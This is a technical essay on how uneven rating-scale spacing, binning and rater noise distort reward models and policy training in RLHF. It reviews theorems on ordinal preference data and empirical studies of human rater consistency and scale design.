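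Using comparisons does not prevent this. Xing shows that if people have a consistent bias toward a familiar format or a concise style, the Bradley–Terry model adds that bias to each output's score and can still fit the data exactly. A developer who tests the model on new comparisons from the same people will find its predictions perfect.

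## When a distorted scale changes which policy looks best

If raters are equally noisy about every output, uneven thresholds leave a reward model's scores in the right order but make some gaps between them too wide and others too narrow. This doesn't matter when a developer only picks the best of several answers, because that depends only on the order. But it can distort the result of anything that adds or averages scores, which includes most training.

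### Picking one output

In best-of-n selection, a developer samples n outputs for one prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. A monotone transformation can't change which score is highest, so the developer keeps the same output. With the uneven thresholds used above (−1.5, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, with noise of $\sigma = 0.5$), outputs of quality −1, 0 and 1 score 1.84, 2.18 and 3.50, so best-of-3 still returns the highest-quality output. The transformation can even differ between prompts, because best-of-n only compares outputs for the same prompt.

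A policy that could learn anything, trained without a penalty, would also be safe from a distorted scale, because it would give the top-scoring output to every prompt. In practice, a network can't improve its answers to all prompts at once, the penalty keeps it close to the original model, and a prompt often leaves out a fact that decides how good an answer is. Training therefore selects among mixtures of good and bad outputs by their average scores.

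### A cautious answer against a guess

Suppose a question has two readings and the prompt doesn't make clear which one the user means. The policy can cover both briefly, for a quality of 0.1, or it can guess, for a quality of 1 half the time and −1 the other half. Guessing has an average quality of 0, so covering both is slightly better.

| | Cautious answer | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| Latent quality | 0.1 | −1 or 1, average 0 |
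| Score, even thresholds | 3.10 | 2.00 or 4.00, average 3.00 |
| Score, uneven thresholds | 2.25 | 1.84 or 3.50, average 2.67 |

With the uneven thresholds, training rewards guessing even though the reward model ranks all three outputs correctly. The category "2" is so wide that most raters give a 2 to both the wrong guess and the cautious answer. A wrong guess therefore scores only 0.41 points lower than the cautious answer, while a right one scores 1.25 points higher. The cautious answer would need a quality of about 0.49 to match guessing.

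The error can also go the other way. If a policy's outputs have average quality $m$ and variance $v$, and $v$ is small, its average score is roughly

$$g(m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,g''(m)\,v$$

where $g''$ is positive if the score curve gets steeper and negative if it flattens. A steepening curve favours policies whose outputs vary a lot, and a flattening curve favours consistent ones. Even an evenly spaced scale flattens near the top. On that scale, a policy that always produces quality 1.5 scores 4.48. A policy that alternates between 0.7 and 2.5 has a higher average quality, 1.6, but scores only 4.34.

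### Penalties and normalised rewards

Developers usually measure how far a policy has drifted from the original (reference) model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when both give every output the same probability. If they multiply it by a strength $\beta$ and subtract it from the reward, the policy with the best total is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(s(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

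where $s(x,y)$ is the reward model's score. The odds of one output against another are therefore the reference model's odds times $\exp(\text{score gap}/\beta)$, so the gaps feed directly into the probabilities.

In a simple example, one prompt has possible outputs of quality −1 and 0, and another has outputs of quality 0 and 1. On each prompt, the two are equally likely before training. With $\beta = 1$ and the true qualities as rewards, the trained policy gives the better output 73% of the time on both prompts. The uneven scores lower this to 58% on the first prompt, where the worse output is bad, and raise it to 79% on the second, where the worse output is already decent.

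A weaker penalty makes the gaps matter less. With $\beta = 0.1$, the policy gives the better output 97% of the time on the first prompt and almost always on the second. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that the penalty is equivalent to allowing only policies within a fixed distance of the original model. Within that limit, the score gaps determine how much training changes the policy on each prompt.

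Some methods, such as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), sample several outputs for each prompt, subtract the group's average reward from each output's reward, and divide by the group's standard deviation. Training makes outputs with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. Normalising removes any affine transformation of the group's scores, so it no longer matters if raters are generous on one kind of prompt. But it doesn't correct distortions in the relative sizes of the gaps between scores within the group. For outputs of quality −1, 0 and 1, the normalised true rewards are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The uneven scores give −0.93, −0.46 and 1.39, so training makes the middle output less likely, even though its quality is average and its likelihood should stay the same.

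Guesses still score higher on average than cautious answers after normalising. In a group of two cautious answers, one right guess and one wrong guess, the normalised scores from the uneven scale are −0.34 for each cautious answer and an average of +0.34 for the guesses.

Dividing by the standard deviation also removes some information about how far apart the scores are. If a group has only two outputs and their scores differ, the normalized scores are always +1 and −1, which preserve only the order. Correcting a comma in response to one prompt then counts as much as correcting a dangerous dose in response to another.

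### When two rewards rank all policies alike

Whitfill and Slocum prove exactly how much a reward can change before it starts to rank policies differently. Two rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ put all policies in the same order of average reward if and only if

$$r_1(x,y) = a\,r_2(x,y) + b(x), \qquad a > 0$$

The constant $b$ can vary from prompt to prompt without changing which policy looks best, because every policy answers every prompt, so $b$ adds the same amount to each policy's score. The factor $a$ must be the same for all prompts, because it sets how much an improvement on one prompt counts relative to an improvement on another.

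The proof uses a third policy that follows the first with probability $\lambda$ and the second otherwise. Under both $r_1$ and $r_2$, its average reward is the average of theirs, weighted by $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ rank all policies the same way, some increasing function converts average rewards under one into average rewards under the other. That function must preserve weighted averages, so its graph is a straight line. The score curve $g$ is not a straight line when the thresholds are uneven, so if policies can produce outputs along its whole length, ranking them by average score must put some pair in the wrong order.

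| Use of the scores | Changes to the scores that make no difference |
|---|---|
| Best-of-n on one prompt | Any monotone transformation, which may differ between prompts |
| Comparing policies by average score | A constant for each prompt, and one positive factor for all prompts |
| Training with a penalty of fixed strength | A constant for each prompt |
| Training on rewards normalised within a group | A constant and a positive factor for each prompt |

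The paper's main theorem is that no algorithm that learns from data containing only the order of outputs can always pick the best policy from a restricted set. The proof uses two models that differ on two prompts, with each model better on one of them. Two developers could agree on which response is better for each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their comparisons would be identical, so any algorithm would choose the same model for both, and that model would be wrong for one of them. In the paper's example, one model fixes a critical medical error, an improvement worth 100, and the other makes two improvements worth 0.2 each. Counting wins favours the second model by two to one.

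The theorem holds only if the available policies are restricted. If a developer could choose any policy, the order of the responses would be enough, because the best policy would give the best response to every prompt. So it matters whether training actually trades performance on some prompts for performance on others. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out examples while training a model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but for 27% of the prompts it ended higher than it started. A higher loss doesn't always mean a worse answer, but it suggests that training sacrificed some performance on those prompts.

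The theorem also assumes that people never make mistakes. If their mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the frequency of each choice shows how much better one option is than another. Whitfill and Slocum give two reasons to doubt this. First, nearly everyone would prefer a text without an obvious spelling error to the same text with one, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so the choice frequencies would make the two improvements look equally important. Second, real datasets usually contain only one comparison of each pair, which gives no frequency. The first reason is harder to answer than the second, because a reward model can make up for single comparisons by pooling evidence from similar pairs.

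Skalse and colleagues reach a compatible result in a more general setting, where an agent takes a series of actions. They count a kind of data as sufficient for a given use if every reward that fits the data leads to the right result. Most of the data sources they study are sufficient for finding and deploying an optimal policy, even though few determine the reward uniquely. Error-free comparisons are a notable exception. When chance affects what happens next, an agent needs to weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely large one, and knowing only the order of the outcomes isn't enough to do that. The choice between the cautious answer and the guess is a simple example.

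Rankings can reveal more about the sizes of rewards when people compare sequences of actions. A sequence's value is the sum of its rewards, so preferring one large reward to two small ones shows that the large one exceeds their sum. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons without mistakes can determine rewards up to a common positive factor in some environments, but in others can leave open every monotone transformation that keeps zero at zero. Comparisons of two single responses to the same prompt don't involve such sums.

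Skalse and colleagues also suggest preserving the order of all policies, not just which one is best, because real training often stops short of the optimum. They left open which rewards preserve that order. Whitfill and Slocum's theorem identifies them for single responses to prompts.

### Averaging ratings to compare systems

Researchers who compare text generators face the same problem even without a reward model. They average the ratings of each system's outputs and declare the system with the higher average better. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, analyse this practice with utility theory. They treat a system as a lottery over texts and a rating as an estimate of how much a person values a text. The average rating estimates the value of the lottery only if equal steps on the scale represent equal differences in value. They cite a survey of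 38 papers that used such scales, in which 31 treated the steps as equal and one gave a reason for doing so.

Their formal result shows that binning alone can reverse a comparison, even when the steps between ratings are equal. Suppose a rater judges each text's value between 0 and 5, then rounds up to a whole number. System X always produces texts worth 3.0, which get a 3. System Y produces texts worth 2.1 half the time and 3.1 the other half, which get a 3 and a 4. X is better on average, 3.0 against 2.6, but Y gets the higher average rating, 3.5 against 3.0. In general, the comparison reverses when rounding raises the worse system's average more than the better system's, by an amount larger than the true difference between them. Rounding adds at most one point, so this can happen only between systems of similar quality, which are usually the ones researchers need to compare.

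This reversal depends on perfectly steady raters. If their evaluations vary with a standard deviation of half a step, the noise acts as dither and the average ratings become about 3.5 for X and 3.1 for Y, which is the right order. So noise largely keeps binning from distorting averages, at least away from the ends of the scale. It does much less to correct for uneven spacing, which reversed the ranking of the cautious answer and the guess at the same noise level.

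A common remedy for differences between raters is z-scoring, which subtracts each rater's average from their ratings and divides by their standard deviation. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that it fails when the steps between ratings are unequal. This follows directly for a single rater, or for raters who share the same thresholds and see the same mix of outputs, because z-scoring then applies the same affine transformation to every rating, so 2.25 and 2.67 keep their order and the guess stays ahead.

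Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend continuous scales, which remove most of the binning but, as with sliders, don't guarantee equal spacing. For open-ended tasks such as story writing, they propose showing people a sample from each of two systems and asking how likely they are to prefer one system's output to the other's. They tested this on stories by people and by GPT-3 models of different sizes, expecting five particular preferences. Their method recovered all five, while averaging five-point ratings recovered two. The result shows that averaging ratings can miss real differences, but because the methods differ in several ways, it doesn't show how much of the failure comes from uneven spacing.

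They also question whether average quality is the right measure. A system that occasionally produces offensive text may be unusable, however good its other outputs are. If users care about the worst case, a developer who compares policies by average quality can still choose the wrong one, even if the reward model measures the differences in quality between outputs perfectly.

### How robust are averages in practice?

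Researchers in other fields have argued for decades about whether these reversals happen often enough to worry about. Norman (2010), in *Likert scales, levels of measurement and the "laws" of statistics*, defends averaging ratings against reviewers who reject papers for doing so. Norman relies mainly on studies of how standard tests behave when their assumptions fail. In one of these, Boneau drew small samples from normal, rectangular and exponential distributions. A test designed to give false positives 5% of the time gave them 4% to 7% of the time in 17 of 20 cases. Norman also reports that ordinary correlations and correlations based only on ranks were almost identical for the same ratings, even when the data were severely skewed. Norman concludes that researchers can use these methods on rating scales without fear of reaching a wrong conclusion.

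These studies establish that the tests draw sound conclusions about the numbers, but not that the numbers put groups in the same order as the underlying quality. Williams explains in *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* that Stevens's rules came from concerns about measurement, which differ from the assumptions of a statistical test. Norman tries to connect the two by treating unequal steps on the scale as another source of oddly distributed data. But with unlimited data, where no test could go wrong, the guess still averages 2.67 and the cautious answer 2.25.

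*Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* shows how differences in spread cause such errors. Two groups with the same latent average can have very different average ratings if one is more spread out, and the inversions described earlier arise in the same way. Liddell and Kruschke add that nobody can reliably detect these errors by looking at averages. Norman's reassurance holds if the two groups' distributions differ only in position, because any increasing score curve then keeps their averages in order. It may not hold when comparing a policy that guesses with one that hedges, because their spreads differ.

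Economists have had the same argument about happiness surveys. *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) argues that these surveys almost never reveal which of two groups is happier on average. The criticism also applies to ordered probit, the remedy Liddell and Kruschke recommend. Unless the groups' variances are exactly equal, one can reverse the result by assuming that happiness follows a lognormal distribution instead of a normal one.

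Suppose the true value of an output is $\exp(u)$ instead of $u$, and the rating thresholds are transformed the same way. Every rating stays the same, but the cautious answer is now worth 1.11 and the guess 1.54 on average, so guessing is better. Ordinal regression measures quality in units of rater noise, and treating those units as equal amounts of value is a further assumption that ratings alone can't test. Researchers could test it by having people choose between lotteries, or by asking them what they would pay for an improvement, as Whitfill and Slocum did.

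Since some transformation can reverse almost any result, it makes sense to ask how extreme it has to be. The difference between two policies' average ratings can be written as a sum over the steps of the scale:

$$\bar r_A - \bar r_B = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} d_k\,\big[P_A(r>k) - P_B(r>k)\big]$$

Here $d_k$ is the size that the developer assigns to the step from category $k$ to $k+1$, normally 1. If all the brackets have the same sign, no choice of step sizes can reverse the result. *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items* (Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues, 2022) recommends checking this before comparing averages. In its invented example, 40 of 100 Marines are never sad and 30 are always sad, while 5 of 100 college students are never sad and 20 are always sad. The students have the higher average, but neither group is sadder across the whole scale. When the cautious answer is compared with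 the guess, the four brackets are +0.08, −0.21, −0.21 and −0.08. The developer would have to make the first step more than six times as large as each of the others to put the cautious answer ahead.

*How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* (Kaiser and Vendrik, 2020) gives a real example from the United States. As income per person rose, fewer people called themselves either "very happy" or "not too happy". Average happiness fell slightly if the answers are scored as equally spaced, but it rose if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is more than 2.11 times the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy". That ratio is not absurd, but even an infinite one would not make the rise statistically significant.

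Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, measured how unevenly people space the steps of a rating scale. Their index is 0 for equal steps and 1 if a single step covers the whole scale. They asked more than 1,100 people in the United States and Britain to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10 and then to place the eleven categories along a line. The average index was between 0.15 and 0.20, and values above 0.5 were rare. About a third of people said they meant the steps to be equal. Kaiser and Lepinteur then recomputed 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers on wellbeing. Some monotone transformation of the scale could reverse the sign of about 60% of the estimates, but a transformation no more uneven than people's actual scale use could reverse only about 25%. Such a mild transformation could reverse almost none of the main results that were statistically significant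 at the 5% level.

The uneven scale used here is extreme by this standard, since the same formula applied to the distances between its thresholds gives 0.5. Thresholds at −1.5, −0.15, 0.675 and 1.5 give 0.175, which is typical of the survey. With these thresholds, the cautious answer scores 2.82 and the guess 2.89. The order is still wrong, but the cautious answer now needs a quality of only about 0.16 to overtake the guess, instead of 0.49. If people rate AI outputs roughly as they rate their own lives, uneven spacing will seldom reverse a large difference between policies but could easily reverse a small one.

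### Adding up several attributes

Best-of-n is no longer protected from a distorted scale when the score is a sum. Suppose raters judge helpfulness and correctness separately, using the uneven thresholds for both, and the developer adds the two scores. One response has a quality of 0.1 on both attributes, and another has 1 for helpfulness and −1 for correctness. The first has the higher total quality, 0.2 against 0, but its total score is lower, 4.50 against 5.34, so best-of-n picks the helpful but incorrect response. These numbers are double those for the cautious answer and the guess, with two attributes in place of two possible outcomes.

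Norman reports an argument that adding ratings solves the problem, because a sum across many items is an interval scale even if each item is ordinal. Liddell and Kruschke find that averaging several ordinal items does not reduce the errors. Which view is right may depend on where the thresholds lie. If all items measure the same quality and have the same uneven thresholds, their average follows the same curve $g$ as a single item. If their thresholds fall in different places, the uneven stretches partly cancel. Adding ratings of different qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness, raises the separate problem of deciding how much a point of one is worth in points of the other.

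HelpSteer2's weights, such as the 0.8 for correctness, apply to ratings, and how much quality a rating point represents depends on the scale's spacing. If raters used the uneven scale for correctness, a small improvement in correctness would have an effective weight of 0.18 at quality −0.5 and 1.41 at quality 1.

Kaiser and Lepinteur's results suggest that uneven scale spacing changes the estimated trade-off between two factors more easily than it reverses the direction of either factor's effect. In a survey of 1.2 million Americans, no monotone transformation of the life satisfaction scale could make unemployment appear beneficial or income appear harmful. If the steps on the scale are assumed equal, compensating someone on the median income for being unemployed would take about $226,000 a year. Allowing steps about as uneven as those people actually use widened the estimate to a range of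 $186,000 to $312,000.

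## What studies of human raters show about noise, categories and spacing

The calculations so far used invented raters with known noise and thresholds. For real raters, researchers have to infer both from the ratings. They need the same person to rate the same output more than once to measure noise, and they need many ratings and an assumption about the shape of the noise distribution to measure spacing.

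### Rating the same thing twice

Most preference datasets never show a rater the same output twice. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found two in which the same person had rated similar items. These were PRISM, the slider dataset described earlier, and PluriHarms, in which people rated how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. The researchers used a language model to find the similar pairs, and called a pair inconsistent if the person's two ratings differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

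The median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs, which is higher than the rate across all pairs. For the gap to be this large, the people who contributed the most pairs must have been much more consistent than the rest.

Some of these differences may be justified, because the prompts in a pair were similar but not identical. The paired ratings in PluriHarms came from seven pairs of prompts, three of which the researchers judged to have the same meaning. For those three, 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person gave a 100 to a request for help defeating a reactor's safety systems and a 0 to a reworded version. In each of the other four pairs, one prompt was clearly more harmful, but in 8% of the paired ratings the less harmful prompt was rated more than 15 points higher.

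PRISM also includes cases where the same person rated an identical reply more than once. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues analysed 44 such cases and found an average difference of 35 points. They had selected only cases where the ratings differed by at least 15 points, so their analysis shows how large contradictions can get but doesn't measure how often they occur.

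They sorted the 44 cases by likely cause. In 25, they concluded that the person had no real opinion to report, as with the greeting. In 14, the person seemed to have formed a judgement on the spot, based on a different consideration each time. For example, someone rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model as 87 and later as 54, perhaps because it looked balanced on one day and evasive on the other.

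Ghafouri and colleagues accept that inconsistency can be informative. Someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and a reward model can reasonably learn it. They object when people have no preference, or when their answers depend on the wording or the order of presentation. A Bradley–Terry model can't distinguish random answers from a weak preference. Suppose people prefer one output to another in 92% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2.46. If 30% of the answers are coin tosses instead, the figure drops to 79% and the learned gap to about 1.36. Shrinking every gap by the same factor would be harmless, but people probably lack opinions on some topics more often than on others.

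### Whether the inconsistency is random

Averaging ratings removes noise only if the noise doesn't push them consistently up or down, and in PluriHarms it seemed to push them down. The less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13.19 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Across annotators, the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict, harmful or not, for 18.6% of prompts.

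The paper's abstract describes the 13 points as the effect of filtering, but the test compares the two halves with each other. If both halves gave the same number of ratings, dropping one would move the overall average by about 6.6 points. Dropping the same number of annotators at random would also change some of these verdicts, because removing votes can flip a close result.

The ends of the slider could explain part of the correlation. Suppose two annotators have the same noise, with a standard deviation of 15 points. If one thinks a set of prompts deserves about 50, two of their ratings of the same prompt will differ by at least 15 points 48% of the time. If the other thinks the prompts deserve 95, their ratings will differ by that much only 30% of the time, because the slider stops at 100. The second annotator rates harm higher and looks more consistent, though both are equally noisy.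 Someone who gives every prompt a 100 is perfectly consistent, but their ratings don't show the developer which prompts are more harmful.

The result is good evidence that filtering by consistency changes what a reward model learns, but weaker evidence that it improves the model, which Ghafouri and colleagues leave as an open question. They also found that demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer can't avoid it by recruiting different people. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose, as a hypothesis to test, another systematic error in which stressful working conditions push many raters' preferences the same way.

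### Three psychiatrists with one rubric

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 responses from four language models to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes practising together and discussing their differences. They then rated each response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, with a written description for every point on the scale.

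The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the responses. Values below 0.40 count as poor. Agreement among the psychiatrists ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 and was lowest for "boundaries", meaning how clearly a response conveys the limits of what an AI can do.

If this disagreement were all random, averaging enough ratings would fix it. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raises the reliability for boundaries from 0.087 to 0.223, but reaching 0.75, which counts as excellent, would take about 32 psychiatrists.

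But much of the disagreement wasn't random. One psychiatrist, Rater C, gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 for boundaries and averaged 2.13, while Rater A gave 3s, 4s and 5s and averaged 3.82. In interviews, Rater C explained that a response got a high grade only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if a response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Averaging the ratings of 32 psychiatrists would blend such standards into a compromise that perhaps none of them holds.

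These figures can overstate the problem for a reward model because the intraclass correlation used here counts one rater's greater strictness as disagreement. All three psychiatrists rated every response, so a stricter one lowers every average by the same amount, and as shown earlier, a shared shift does no harm.

The same applies to a second statistic in the study, Krippendorff's alpha, which was −0.203 for boundaries. A constant difference in strictness between raters can make alpha negative, so the value does not necessarily mean, as Jafari and colleagues take it to, that when one rater scored a response high, the others scored it low. If one rater gave every response a 2, another a 3 and a third a 4, alpha would be about −0.5, even though they would not disagree about the order of any two responses.

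The more serious problem is that Rater C's ratings for boundaries hardly vary. Rater C gave a 2 in 92% of all cases, and in 96% of the cases where Rater A gave a 4. Rater C has a clear view of what a good response looks like, but under the rubric nearly all responses fall on the same side of that standard and get the same rating. This is binning, and it would remain even if Rater C were perfectly consistent.

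The psychiatrists also disagreed more when mistakes could do more harm. Their ratings differed from the mean of all three by an average of about 0.60 points for responses that risked encouraging suicidal thoughts or hallucinations, and 0.46 for responses about attention deficit disorder. Three psychiatrists are too few to represent the profession. Each also rated every response only once, so the study can't show how much of the remaining disagreement reflects settled opinion and how much would have changed a week later.

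### How many categories are enough

We can use the rater model from the first section to calculate how much information a rating scale loses through binning. Suppose latent quality is normally distributed, the thresholds are optimal, and the developer gives each category the best numerical value. The table shows how much of the variation in quality a single rating preserves for a rater with no noise and for one whose noise is as large as the differences in quality.

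| Categories | Steady rater | Noisy rater |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 32% |
| 3 | 81% | 40% |
| 5 | 92% | 46% |
| 7 | 96% | 48% |
| 10 | 98% | 49% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 50% |

Most of the gain comes in the first few steps. For the noisy rater, replacing a five-point scale with an ideal slider raises the figure from 46% to 50%, while keeping the five-point scale and asking a second person raises it to about 63%. This comparison shows a small number of categories at its best, because badly placed thresholds lose more. The boundaries factor nominally had five categories, but Rater C used little more than one.

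The calculation also assumes that people are equally noisy on every scale, which only an experiment can check. Psychologists have run such experiments for decades. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites several as evidence that the number of points on a scale affects both reliability and how people rate. In the paper's experiment, 12 graduate students and six language models rated the same 150 items three times, on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items came from six tasks, including judging toxic text, summaries and answers to open questions.

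Agreement (intraclass correlation) between the students' average and the language models' average was 0.853 on the 0-to-5 scale, 0.805 on 0 to 10 and 0.840 on 0 to 100. The 0-to-5 scale gave the highest agreement on average, but Li and colleagues warn that the best scale can depend on the task and advise checking each task separately. For open questions from MT-Bench, a set of conversations for testing chatbots, the 0-to-10 scale gave the highest agreement.

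Li and colleagues let all raters use fractions, so a student could enter 3.7 on the shortest scale. They did this to isolate the effect of the numbers printed at the ends of each scale, so the experiment doesn't test binning, although it looks like it does.

The students also agreed with each other best on the 0-to-5 scale. Li and colleagues report the reliability of the average of all 12 students' ratings. Converted to a single student, their figures are 0.65 for the 0-to-5 scale, 0.57 for 0-to-10 and 0.63 for 0-to-100. It would be odd if people agreed well on the 0-to-5 and 0-to-100 scales but poorly on the 0-to-10 scale. The drop came almost entirely from the six men, whose joint reliability fell from 0.904 on the 0-to-5 scale to 0.836 on the 0-to-10 scale, while the women's stayed at 0.93. With so few people, a couple of students who used the 0-to-10 scale differently could have caused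 the drop.

The intraclass correlation rises when the items differ more, even if the raters are equally noisy. Li and colleagues pooled six very different tasks, whereas the psychiatrists rated variations on one, so the students' much higher correlation doesn't show that they were more reliable.

A quarter of the way through the pilot annotations for *IntelliAsk*, the team noticed that scores were clustering at 1 and 5, so they replaced the five-point scale with three yes-or-no ratings. If raters hardly use the middle categories, dropping them loses little recorded information. The yes-or-no ratings could still miss differences that raters noticed, since two questions that both get a 5 may differ.

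The ratings in the main study may have piled up at the ends partly because of which questions were sampled. Questions written by human reviewers averaged 1.57 out of 3, while those from one of the language models, Qwen2.5-32B, averaged 0.05. The sample therefore included many questions that the annotators considered worthless, which would explain many of the 1s. The middle categories could also have been narrow. The annotators were the paper's own authors, so a shared habit of giving extreme ratings would not have shown up as disagreement. Asking them to compare pairs of questions that had both received a 5 would have tested this.

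### Measuring the width of a category

In the 1920s, the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone began measuring attitudes with statements that judges had placed along a scale. In one version, the method of equal-appearing intervals, the researcher assumes that the categories are equally wide. A later version, the method of successive intervals, estimates the widths instead. Edwards and Thurstone describe the procedure in *An Internal Consistency Check for Scale Values*. People sort items into ordered categories, the researcher constructs a continuous scale from the results, and each item's value is the median of its judgements on that scale.

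The construction usually relies on the normal distribution. Suppose many people rate two outputs from 1 to 5, with these results:

| Share of ratings | Above 1 | Above 2 | Above 3 | Above 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output A | 93.3% | 69.1% | 50.0% | 15.9% |
| Output B | 69.1% | 30.9% | 15.9% | 2.3% |

If the noise is normal and 93.3% of output A's ratings exceed a threshold, that threshold lies 1.5 standard deviations below A's quality, because $\Phi(1.5) = 0.933$. The same conversion for the other three shares puts the four thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0 and 1 standard deviations from A's quality. Category 3 lies between the second and third thresholds, so it is 0.5 standard deviations wide, while categories 2 and 4 are each 1 wide.

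As a check, output B's shares convert to thresholds at −0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2 relative to B's quality, which gives the same three widths and places B one unit below A. If the widths had differed, at least one assumption would have been wrong. The noise might not be normal, or people might be noisier about one output than the other. This check needs at least two outputs, because any set of shares fits a single output.

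*On a method of multiple-presentation scaling of successive intervals*, a 1958 thesis, uses the noise in a person's ratings as the unit of measurement. The same person rates the same item repeatedly. If the answers fall in two or more categories, the author treats this as an interval of uncertainty, assumes that its width is the same along the whole scale, and estimates the scale points from it by least squares.

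The assumption of constant noise is doubtful for ratings of AI outputs. If people are less certain about mediocre answers than about very good or very bad ones, their ratings of mediocre answers will spread over more categories. A method that assumes constant noise will then make the middle categories look narrow. The raters gave very different scores to a greeting and presumably more consistent ones to a plainly wrong answer, which suggests that noise varies with content. Checking several outputs against each other, as in the table, can reveal this problem but can't correct it.

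### Gaps built into labels and instructions

People who design rating forms sometimes make the steps uneven on purpose. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an old manual on rating workers, advises anyone writing five phrases for a scale to make the second and fourth closer in meaning to the middle one than to the extremes, but to print all five at equal distances. Raters then use more of the scale, because they will leave the middle for a smaller difference. As a result, the steps near the middle represent smaller differences than the steps at the ends.

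The manual also warns against the words "excellent", "good", "fair" and "poor". Engineers who test telephone and video quality use almost the same words on their standard scale. People call a sample excellent, good, fair, poor or bad, and the engineers average the answers as 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. When researchers in that field asked people to place the words along a line, they generally found that the gaps were unequal and differed between languages. Numbered scales can have unequal gaps too, as Kaiser and Lepinteur's survey of life satisfaction showed.

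Detailed instructions can make the spacing even more uneven. OpenAI asked raters to score news summaries from 1 to 7 on accuracy and three other qualities. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) reprints the rules. A summary with no incorrect or misleading statements gets a 7 for accuracy. A summary that contains anything the article doesn't mention, however small, gets at most a 5, and if the addition is substantial, it gets a 4.

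A trivial unsupported detail therefore lowers the score by at least two points, while a substantial one lowers it by only one more. Raters have little reason to give a 6, except perhaps to a summary that is slightly misleading without adding anything. A regression reward model trained on these scores would learn that removing one tiny slip is worth twice as much as reducing a serious invention to a tiny slip. OpenAI may have wanted that, since a strict rule against additions is easy to apply. Either way, the gap comes from the instructions, so raters who follow them carefully will reproduce it every time.

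### Severity ratings from different groups

In safety ratings, groups of people may also use the same scale differently. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) studied how people of different ethnicities, ages and genders rated AI-generated images. These people rated each image and its prompt from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful). Trained raters also used written guidelines to judge the same items as safe or unsafe.

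Mishra and colleagues examined each step of the scale without assuming normal noise. For every score, they calculated what share of the items with that score the trained raters had called unsafe. If each step represents a real increase in severity, this share should be higher for items scored 1 than for items scored 0, higher again for items scored 2, and so on. They combined these increases into one measure that penalizes any fall in the share. A separate measure shows how well the scores distinguish unsafe items from safe ones overall.

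The East Asian and Latinx groups had the lowest results on the first measure but were similar to other groups on the second. Among the East Asian raters as a whole, the share of unsafe items did not rise consistently as the score went from 1 to 3. These raters could tell safe from unsafe items about as well as the other groups, but their choice of 1, 2 or 3 was only weakly related to severity as the trained raters understood it. A regression reward model would still treat the difference between a 1 and a 3 as half the length of the scale.

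This could be spacing distortion, with three categories covering a narrow band of severity, or the group may perceive severity differently from whoever wrote the guidelines. The analysis can't separate the two. When Mishra and colleagues compared each group with all the other crowd raters instead of the trained raters, the lowest results on both measures shifted to the Black groups. How informative the same ratings look therefore depends on whose judgement counts as correct. Mishra and colleagues say that true severity can't be observed, and they advise against using the measures to exclude groups.

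They also found differences between groups in a second dataset, in which people rated 107,620 online comments for toxicity from 0 to 4. The scores of people to whom religion was important agreed less with the rest of the crowd's about which comments were more toxic. People aged 18 to 24 had the highest combined results. The researchers who collected the data had noted that the comments came from websites that young people use most, so the reason may simply be that these raters understood the slang.

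### Separating the rater from the output

When several people rate overlapping sets of outputs, a statistical model can estimate the quality of each output and the habits of each rater together. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish use the many-facet Rasch model, a widely used model of rater behaviour from educational testing. It starts from the probability $P_k$ that a rater gives category $k$ and compares it with the probability of the category just below:

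$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta - \delta - \rho - \tau_k$$

Here $\theta$ is the output's latent quality, $\delta$ is the attribute's difficulty (accuracy, for instance, may be harder to score well on than coherence), $\rho$ is the rater's severity, and $\tau_k$ is that rater's threshold between the two categories. If $\theta - \delta - \tau_k$ is 0.5, a rater of average severity ($\rho = 0$) who has narrowed the choice to these two categories picks the higher one 62% of the time. A rater with $\rho = 1$ picks it 38% of the time.

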